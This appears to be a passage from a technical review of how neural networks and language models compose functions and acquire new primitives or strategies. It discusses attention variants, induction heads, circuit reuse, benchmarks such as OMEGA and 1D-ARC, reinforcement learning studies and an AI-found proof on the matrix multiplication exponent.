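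The second task is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. Each panel contains four whole numbers from 0 to 7, and each number follows one of eight rules along the row. One rule is addition, starting again from 0 after 7, so 5 and 6 give 3. The network is given eight panels and must predict all four numbers in the ninth. The numbers appear in a different order in each column, so the network must also work out which ones belong together.

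Schug and colleagues withheld a quarter of the rule combinations from training. With enough training problems and large enough networks, every type of transformer solved about 80% of the problems based on withheld combinations. A classifier could again identify the rules from the latent code, especially in later layers. Addition and subtraction had very similar codes. Transformers with a single head did noticeably worse on withheld combinations, as the hypernetwork account predicts.

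If mixing operations is what helps, making the operations more powerful should help more. Schug and colleagues tested this with a variant of attention called HYLA, which puts a nonlinear step between the two mixed matrices:

$$y_q = \sum_k W'_{q,k}\,\text{ReLU}\big(W_{q,k}\, x_k\big).$$

HYLA uses the same code to mix both matrices, so it needs no extra weights. On fuzzy logic, its accuracy fell less than ordinary attention's as more combinations were withheld, while the two differed little on trained functions. On the Raven task, it helped most with small networks and few training problems. HYLA also rescales the scores across heads, and the improvement required both changes.

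These comparisons support the account, but they are between different designs. A more direct test, which they don't include, would be to change the code inside a trained network and see whether the network then carries out a different rule. Earlier researchers had also found that they could remove most heads from some layers of trained transformers with little loss, which fits poorly with a theory in which the computation depends on how heads are mixed. Schug and colleagues suggest that one module may have taken over in such layers, as often happens in modular networks. They trained all their models from scratch and left large pretrained models for later work.

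### Two routes to the same answer

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate results in pretrained models. Their 18 tasks all have the form $g(f(x))$. In one task, the model has to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". The prompt contains ten examples of inputs and final answers, and the model has to answer immediately.

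Models often failed to combine two steps even when they could do each one separately. Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed in 20% to 100% of such cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion weights. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can reason before it answers, failed in 18% of these cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

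Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to read the intermediate results. A language model's last step turns its final internal vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the vectors from earlier layers to rank the words at each layer. If "authentic" ranks highly in the middle layers and "auténtico" ranks highly in the later ones, the model has probably worked out the opposite first and then translated it. They score each word as one divided by its rank, so a word in first place gets 1 and one in tenth place gets 0.1.

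In the model with 3 billion weights, they found two routes to a correct answer. On the compositional route, the intermediate result appears before the answer, as it did for nearly every word in the Spanish task. On the direct route, the intermediate result doesn't appear. For example, when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, there was almost never a trace of the director's name. Most cases clearly followed one route, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Tasks that look alike could take different routes, and "add 100, then double" produced a mixture of both.

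The strength of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$), and with just 12 tasks, the relation could well be chance. Whether the model could get from input to answer by a fixed shift predicted the route much better. Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to approximate each answer's vector by adding the same vector to every input of a task. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate result appeared ($r^2 = 0.65$). Four other models showed the same pattern, with an average $r^2$ of 0.66.

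Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives are whatever its training taught it to represent well, and that it composes functions only when it has not learned a direct route. Going from a film to its director's birth year could then be a single primitive for the model, although a person would call it two steps. This is plausible, but the logit lens can miss intermediate results that a model stores in another form. A second decoding method and an intervention on the internal vectors gave similar results, which reduces this concern. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether the compositional route generalises better than the direct one. One would expect it to, since a direct route has to be learned separately for each pair of functions.

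### Two layers that cooperate

In the best-understood example of composition inside transformers, two attention heads work together to copy a repeated sequence. If a text contains 7 4 1 9 and later 7 4, the next symbol is probably 1. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) describes how two layers predict that symbol.

1. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, adds information about each symbol to the position after it. The position that holds the 1 now also carries the information "preceded by 4".
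2. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, starts from the latest 4 and looks for a position that carries "preceded by 4". It finds the 1 and copies it.

The first head deals only with position and the second only with matching, so the pair works for any symbols. For this, the second head has to be able to read what the first one writes. If the first head writes with the matrix $W_{OV}$ and the second matches with $W_{QK}$, the match between symbols $x$ and $y$ has the score

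$$x^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, y.$$

When the product of the two matrices is close to a multiple of the identity, the score is highest when $x$ and $y$ are the same symbol.

Song and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with a repeated segment of 10 to 19 symbols, then tested them on repeated segments of 25 symbols with different symbol frequencies. A one-layer transformer learned only which symbols were common. A two-layer transformer did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps its errors fell sharply on both kinds of sequence, as the two matrices came into alignment. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the transformer did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise a small pool.

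This shows that training can assemble one function from two simpler operations. It is not yet functional generalisation, because a new sequence to copy is a new input to a function the network was trained on.

Song and colleagues identified induction heads in pretrained models by their behaviour on repeated random symbols, then tested the models on other tasks with these heads removed. One task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and another was to sort words into sports, plants and animals. Removing 50 induction heads made little difference when the prompts used ordinary names and labels. When arbitrary symbols replaced these, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did.

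The table gives the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems that they worked through step by step. The altered problems replace names and objects with symbols.

| Model and problems | Nothing removed | 250 random heads removed | 250 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, original | 59% | 50% | 1% |
| Llama2-70B, altered | 87% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama3-70B, original | 89% | 87% | 51% |
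| Llama3-70B, altered | 96% | 94% | 51% |

This is good evidence of reuse, because the test that identified the heads did not involve people, plants or arithmetic. The heads also seem to be interchangeable. Swapping the matching matrices among induction heads did little harm, but replacing them with matrices from other heads did a lot. Song and colleagues attribute this to a "common bridge", a small set of directions that many heads use for writing and reading. Removing those directions from a quarter of all heads badly damaged copying, while keeping only those directions caused a mild loss. The networks that failed on CTL++ lacked such a shared format, since their functions used different vectors for the same symbol.

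However, the reused part is very general, because almost any task that refers back to the prompt needs copying. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model has a reusable part for something as specific as reversing a string.

### Compositional representations without compositional generalisation

The tensor product vectors that McCoy and colleagues fitted to trained networks also pass the intervention test. To change the third letter of the list Q, M, Z to U, the researchers subtract the vector for "Z in third place" from the network's encoding and add the vector for "U in third place". A network trained to reverse lists should then output U, M, Q.

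They made 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, and the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. One edit moved "polite" from the tourists in a sentence to the economists. Another changed which of two list functions a piece of code called, and the model gave the other function's output in 95% of cases. This second edit changes which function the model is told to run, but doesn't identify the part of the network that runs it.

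McCoy and colleagues also checked that the networks don't store a separate vector for each pairing of a letter and a position. They fitted their vectors without any list that had C in third place, for example, then tested them on lists that did. If a list had three unfamiliar pairings, guessing which letter went in which position would succeed one time in six. The fitted vectors did much better than guessing for almost all the networks, so those networks must combine letters and positions in a regular way.

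It is tempting to conclude that such networks will handle new combinations, but only the fitted vectors faced new pairings. The networks had trained on all of them. McCoy and colleagues argue that a network might develop compositional representations only for combinations it has encountered, and they illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector. Suppose it learns (1, 1) for "man", (1, 2) for "woman" and (4, 1) for "king". The regular pattern then puts "queen" at

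$$(4,1) - (1,1) + (1,2) = (4,2).$$

If "queen" occurs in training, its vector may well end up there. But word2vec is a lookup table, and only training connects its entries. If "queen" never occurs, its vector stays where it started, perhaps at (−3, 0), even though all the other words fit the pattern perfectly.

The argument shows only what is possible. A transformer computes its encodings with shared weights, so a new combination does not start from a random vector. Still, the argument would explain some otherwise puzzling results. Networks trained on COGS often fail when a noun they have seen only as a subject appears as an object. In the image networks of Uselis and colleagues, colours and shapes were easy to decode well before the networks could reliably handle new pairings. Researchers who find compositional structure in a network therefore still need to test it on held-out compositions.

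### One part, several functions

Researchers who look for reuse usually start from circuits, the sets of components that a model needs for a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models with 2 to 4 billion weights for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They disabled each task's circuit and measured the effect on all six tasks.

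When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, different tasks shared most of their circuits, and the sharing extended to unrelated tasks. Under one method of finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. Under a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Parts that every task needs are more like general support for the network than reusable primitives.

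Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Whether two functions appear to share a part may therefore depend on the method used.

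Other recent studies found more selective sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the heads that represent a given task were the same for two styles of prompt, and that they produced the same outputs for both. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. But a head used in two tasks often produced different outputs for each, so finding the same head in two circuits does not show that it does the same job in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a change in which facts a head responds to from a change in how its output affects later components.

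*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses interventions to come closer to showing reuse. It examines attention heads that make a model repeat material from its prompt. Separate searches for different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core whose effect carried over to other families of meaning. Like induction heads, this core performs a very general operation, following the context.

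Even a successful transfer can be misleading. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares tasks that all end in "yes" or "no", and states that the shared heads might be weighing evidence or merely producing the answer. Its comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. A clearer test would use functions with known primitives, such as reverse and shift. Researchers could find the part of the network that reverses strings in the trained functions, then disable it while the network computes a held-out composition of the two. If that part is a reusable primitive, the reversal should fail and the shift should still work.

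## Can a model acquire a primitive its training tasks never contained?

Every function a computer can carry out is a composition of a few very simple operations on bits, so none of them is new relative to those operations. At the other extreme, if every function counts as its own primitive, then every function absent from training is new. To claim that a model has acquired a new primitive, a researcher has to choose a set of primitives between these extremes.

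### When is a function new?

Suppose the only primitive is a shift by one place, applied to four-digit strings. A shift by seven is in its closure because it is the same as seven shifts by one. Reversal is outside the closure. Repeated shifts turn 4719 into 7194, 1947 and 9471, and then back into 4719. If you read each of these strings as a circle, 7 always comes straight after 4. The reversed string is 9174, where 9 comes straight after 4, so no number of shifts can produce it.

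If the shift is replaced with smaller primitives that each swap two neighbouring digits, reversal becomes a recombination of known parts, although the function itself is the same as before. Three swaps turn 4719 into 7419, then 7149, then 7194, which is the result of a shift by one. Three more give 1794, 1974 and finally 9174, the reversal of 4719.

| Primitives | Functions in the closure | Reversal | Replace each digit by the next one up |
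|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one | 4 | outside | outside |
| Shift and reverse | 8 | inside, in one step | outside |
| Swap neighbours | 24 | inside, in six steps | outside |
| Operations on bits | all | inside | inside |

The number of steps matters too. $\mathcal{C}_k(P)$ denotes the set of functions that can be produced in at most $k$ steps, where each step applies one primitive from a set $P$. If $P$ contains only the swaps, reversing four digits takes at least six steps, so reversal is in $\mathcal{C}_6(P)$ but not in $\mathcal{C}_5(P)$.

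Even when a composition exists, a model may have no realistic chance of finding it. Of the 729 possible sequences of six swaps, 16 reverse a four-digit string, so a model choosing at random would succeed about 2% of the time. Reversing ten digits takes at least 45 swaps, and a random sequence of 45 would succeed about once in 32 quadrillion attempts. A useful claim of novelty therefore has to specify the primitives, the composition operator, the number of steps and the number of attempts, and provide evidence that the model had learned the primitives separately. The transformers that failed on unfamiliar fuzzy-logic terms apparently had not learned them separately.

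### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) built a puzzle solver with 11 hand-written primitives, including recolouring, moving, filling and hollowing out an object. The solver describes each object by its colour, centre and shape, using vectors that bind fillers to roles much as Smolensky's do. It searches for the simplest set of operations that explains the example pairs, then trains very small networks to predict when each operation applies and with what settings.

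On 1D-ARC, the solver got 83.1% of 900 puzzles right. It solved all the puzzles that required moving a block one, two or three cells, and all those that required ordinary filling or hollowing out. But it solved only 12% of the flips and 28% of the mirrors, because its vocabulary has no operation for reflecting an object. GPT-4 averaged about 42% on the benchmark but solved 70% of the flips. A learned vocabulary can also lack reflection. Fehr and Torr's hypernetwork, for example, averaged 9.14% on withheld transformations and scored zero on flips and mirrors.

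The solver could explain all the examples in 90% of the mirror puzzles, far more than it could solve. Its "generate" operation can draw any object, so the solver can reproduce a reflected block in an example without a rule for reflection. To answer the query, it needs a rule that works for a new block, but its small networks have only three examples to learn one from.

The solver also can't apply several operations in a row to the same object, so the set of functions it can build is not much larger than its set of operations. Some failures have other causes. For example, the solver has a recolouring operation but solved only 32% of the puzzles where the colour depended on comparing the sizes of objects, probably because its rules process one object at a time.

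Joffe and Eliasmith acknowledge that they assumed a vocabulary and did not explain where one comes from. A vocabulary built for one kind of task is called a domain-specific language (DSL), and they say a general solver would have to be "DSL-open", meaning it could discover new transformations while working on a puzzle. Their solver scored 3.0% on the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, which draw on a much wider range of transformations.

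### OMEGA's tests of new strategies

*OMEGA* tests a similar case in mathematics, where a model may be able to perform all the basic operations but not find the strategy a problem needs. The benchmark uses 40 programs to generate problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, at several levels of difficulty. Its three tests follow the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

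| Test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on harder problems | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two separately trained skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961; find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
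| Transformative: a different method | Solve $-36x^3+272x^2-412x-240=0$ | Solve $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$ |

In the compositional problem, the polynomials factor as $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. A model has to extend the idea of a common divisor from whole numbers to polynomials and combine it with factoring.

The transformative problem looks like its training problem but needs another approach. The cubic has the roots 5, 3 and −4/9, which a model can find by testing fractions. The other equation has no fractional roots, so that method fails. The substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into

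$$t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4,$$

which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$ with the solutions 8 and −4. Either one gives $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4} \approx 0.196$. Every step uses ordinary algebra, so the strategy lies in the closure of operations that the model knows. The hard part is thinking of the substitution, because nothing in the training problems suggests it.

The researchers first tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. All four did well on easy problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as difficulty increased. Arithmetic mistakes only partly explained the drop. When DeepSeek-R1 got the rank of a matrix wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning on the easiest problems and less than 40% on the hardest, with guesses about the answer accounting for much of the difference. These models date from early 2025, and much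 stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each test. On the exploratory test, accuracy in logic puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and 53 on harder problems, while accuracy in geometry rose by only 31 and 8 points.

Training also produced large gains on some isolated skills in the compositional test. Accuracy on rotated polygons, for example, started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. Accuracy on problems that combined two skills usually rose by about 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all when the skills were common divisors and polynomial roots. For two other pairs, accuracy rose by 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank substantially when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a related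 one.

On the transformative test, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one of the seven settings, but the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on a few simple variants. For matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones by 30 points, from 70%.

These results are good evidence that training on one method did not lead this model to develop another, but weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning can teach a new strategy. The familiar method earned full reward throughout training, so a different one could not have earned more.

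*RL Grokking Recipe*, from much of the same team, found a similar limit in programming. A model trained on simulations of bouncing balls still scored near zero on special cases where the ball repeats its path exactly. Again, training had not rewarded the model for solving such cases.

### Does reinforcement learning select or create strategies?

Other experiments do reward the model on problems it could not solve before, and researchers disagree about what the model learns from them. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, Yang Yue and others found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved accuracy when a model had one attempt per problem. With many attempts, the version without reinforcement learning did as well or better. Yue and his co-authors concluded that the training makes a model choose its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones.

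The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success, which also supports this view. It also describes a finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions does extend the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. This is easier to explain, since the solutions come from outside the model.

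The best recent evidence for selection comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which combines two versions of Qwen3-4B, from before and after reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone produced 35% of the gain.

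This shows that the untrained model could write most of a good solution, but a few changes can still make a large difference. The mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which the trained model supplied about 250. If the untrained model had a 90% chance of getting each of those tokens right, and all 250 mattered, its chance of getting them all right would be $0.9^{250}$, or about four in a trillion. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the untrained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models later disagreed, accuracy was only 14.7%.

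*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers more direct support for selection. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong at first and right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, about 24% of its single attempts were already correct, so the problems were within its reach. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

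On the other side, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) used a task in which every step can be checked. Its invented grammar has 20 letters, each standing for one or more longer strings. A primitive step replaces one of those strings with its letter. For example, if the rules allow ae → c and bc → a, a model can reduce bae to bc and then to a.

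They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of such steps, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long word to a given letter. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the answer. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems with primitive steps alone, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as going straight from bae to a.

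The test had 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After training on the three easier levels, it could solve problems at all five within 16 attempts. It first got better at primitive steps, then found shortcuts and reused them on later problems. The shortcuts were mostly valid, although the reward would have accepted invalid ones that led to the right letter.

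The pretraining data also mattered. When it contained few runs of consecutive reductions, reinforcement learning did not reliably produce shortcuts. Increasing the total number of reductions without adding such runs did not help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same kind of learning in Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits whose operations had unfamiliar names. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly applied the shortcut

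$$X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \rightarrow X$$

in seven of nine test circuits, although training had never shown or required it. Here $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false, and "$X$ or false" is just $X$. The model had learned similar shortcuts in training, so this was a modest extension of a known idea.

The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the starting model would almost never use. It does not show that the model acquired a primitive from outside the closure, because every valid shortcut combines the grammar's rules or the circuits' basic operations. The model's new ability is to do in one step what used to take several.

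*RL Grokking Recipe* introduces a programming language whose programs sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. A program can use only two kinds of component, one that removes a colour from the front of the tape and one that adds a colour to the end. In one family of problems, the program must accept any tape that contains a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

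Rewarding only complete solutions therefore taught the model nothing, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, until the model occasionally found a full solution. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit did not work on a harder family of problems, where the model never found a complete solution. Practising on other problems first helped only if they were related to the target. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model well, but equally difficult number-comparison problems did not, which suggests that the model was building on related skills. The prompt described both components of the language, so the model had to learn how to combine them but not invent them.

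Two other studies support the idea that intermediate successes matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewards for each correct step raised a model's accuracy on a reasoning task to over 90%. The model joined partial solutions into complete ones that differed from those in its training data. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum designed to push models beyond what they could already solve. It raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models and by 10.3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore left the models slightly worse on this measure than before, which fits Yue's finding.

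The two sides are partly describing different timescales of training. A single reinforcement learning update can only strengthen something the current model produces, so it is a kind of selection. But each update also changes what the model is likely to produce next. After thousands of updates, the model may regularly find solutions that the original would not have found in any practical number of attempts. This depends on partial successes along the way, which easier problems or partial credit can provide. Without them, the missing strategy does not appear, as with Krishnamurthy's models that knew only one way of solving an equation.

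### What can AI-found mathematics tell us?

In November 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. The school method needs about $n^3$ operations to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating this trick on larger matrices lowers the exponent to about 2.81 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). Later work lowered it to about 2.37.

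OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and the November paper adds a proof that no method can do better. According to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, the paper's exact bound is that any method must use at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting those by fixed numbers. For $n = 256$ this is 131,072, twice the number of entries in one of the matrices. The school method uses about 16.8 million. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof is partly machine-checked and that the result contradicts the conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would have made multiplying two large matrices hardly more work than writing them out.

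Strassen's method and OpenAI's both consist only of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, so both lie in the closure of school arithmetic. Every proof that a computer can check is likewise a sequence of steps that follow a small set of logical rules. At that level, all mathematics recombines known parts, even the work people consider most original. Whether the model recombined known techniques is a more interesting question, but mathematicians have no agreed list of techniques to check its work against.

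People outside OpenAI can still compare the proofs with earlier work. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the October method, and Rafael Pass has published an independent proof of the same bound. Work like this makes familiar ideas easier to identify. But a familiar technique in the proof would not show that the model took it from a paper, because the model could have worked it out again. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that the model had devised it, but without access to the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that the model had trained on something similar.

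One part of the proof seems to go beyond assembling published theorems. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that the November paper also solves a problem open since the 1970s, which is how much work it takes to decide whether all the items in a list are different. The model proved that the work must grow faster than the length of the list, and used this result to prove its main theorem. No one had asked for the result, and OpenAI had not noticed it. This is evidence that the model can build a useful intermediate result that was missing from the literature, although the result could still rest on a new combination of known techniques.

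An open problem has an advantage over a benchmark, because no published solution exists for the model to have memorised. Solving one therefore shows that the model can produce a result new to mathematics, but not which part of the system was responsible. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and search could all have contributed. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research problems, and by late November its public collection contained 730 manuscripts in 375 series. Each selected result took an average of about three hours of heavy computation. Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the comparison in the reinforcement learning experiments, because they would need the model from before that training as well as the final one.

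A model with a documented training set could provide a better test. Researchers could train it on data that excludes a technique and everything derived from it, then give the model a problem that the technique solves. For example, they could train a model only on mathematics from before 1969 and ask for a faster way to multiply matrices. If it found Strassen's method, they would know it had not learned the method from an example. They could then vary which related ideas the training data included, to find out which ones the model needed to discover the method.
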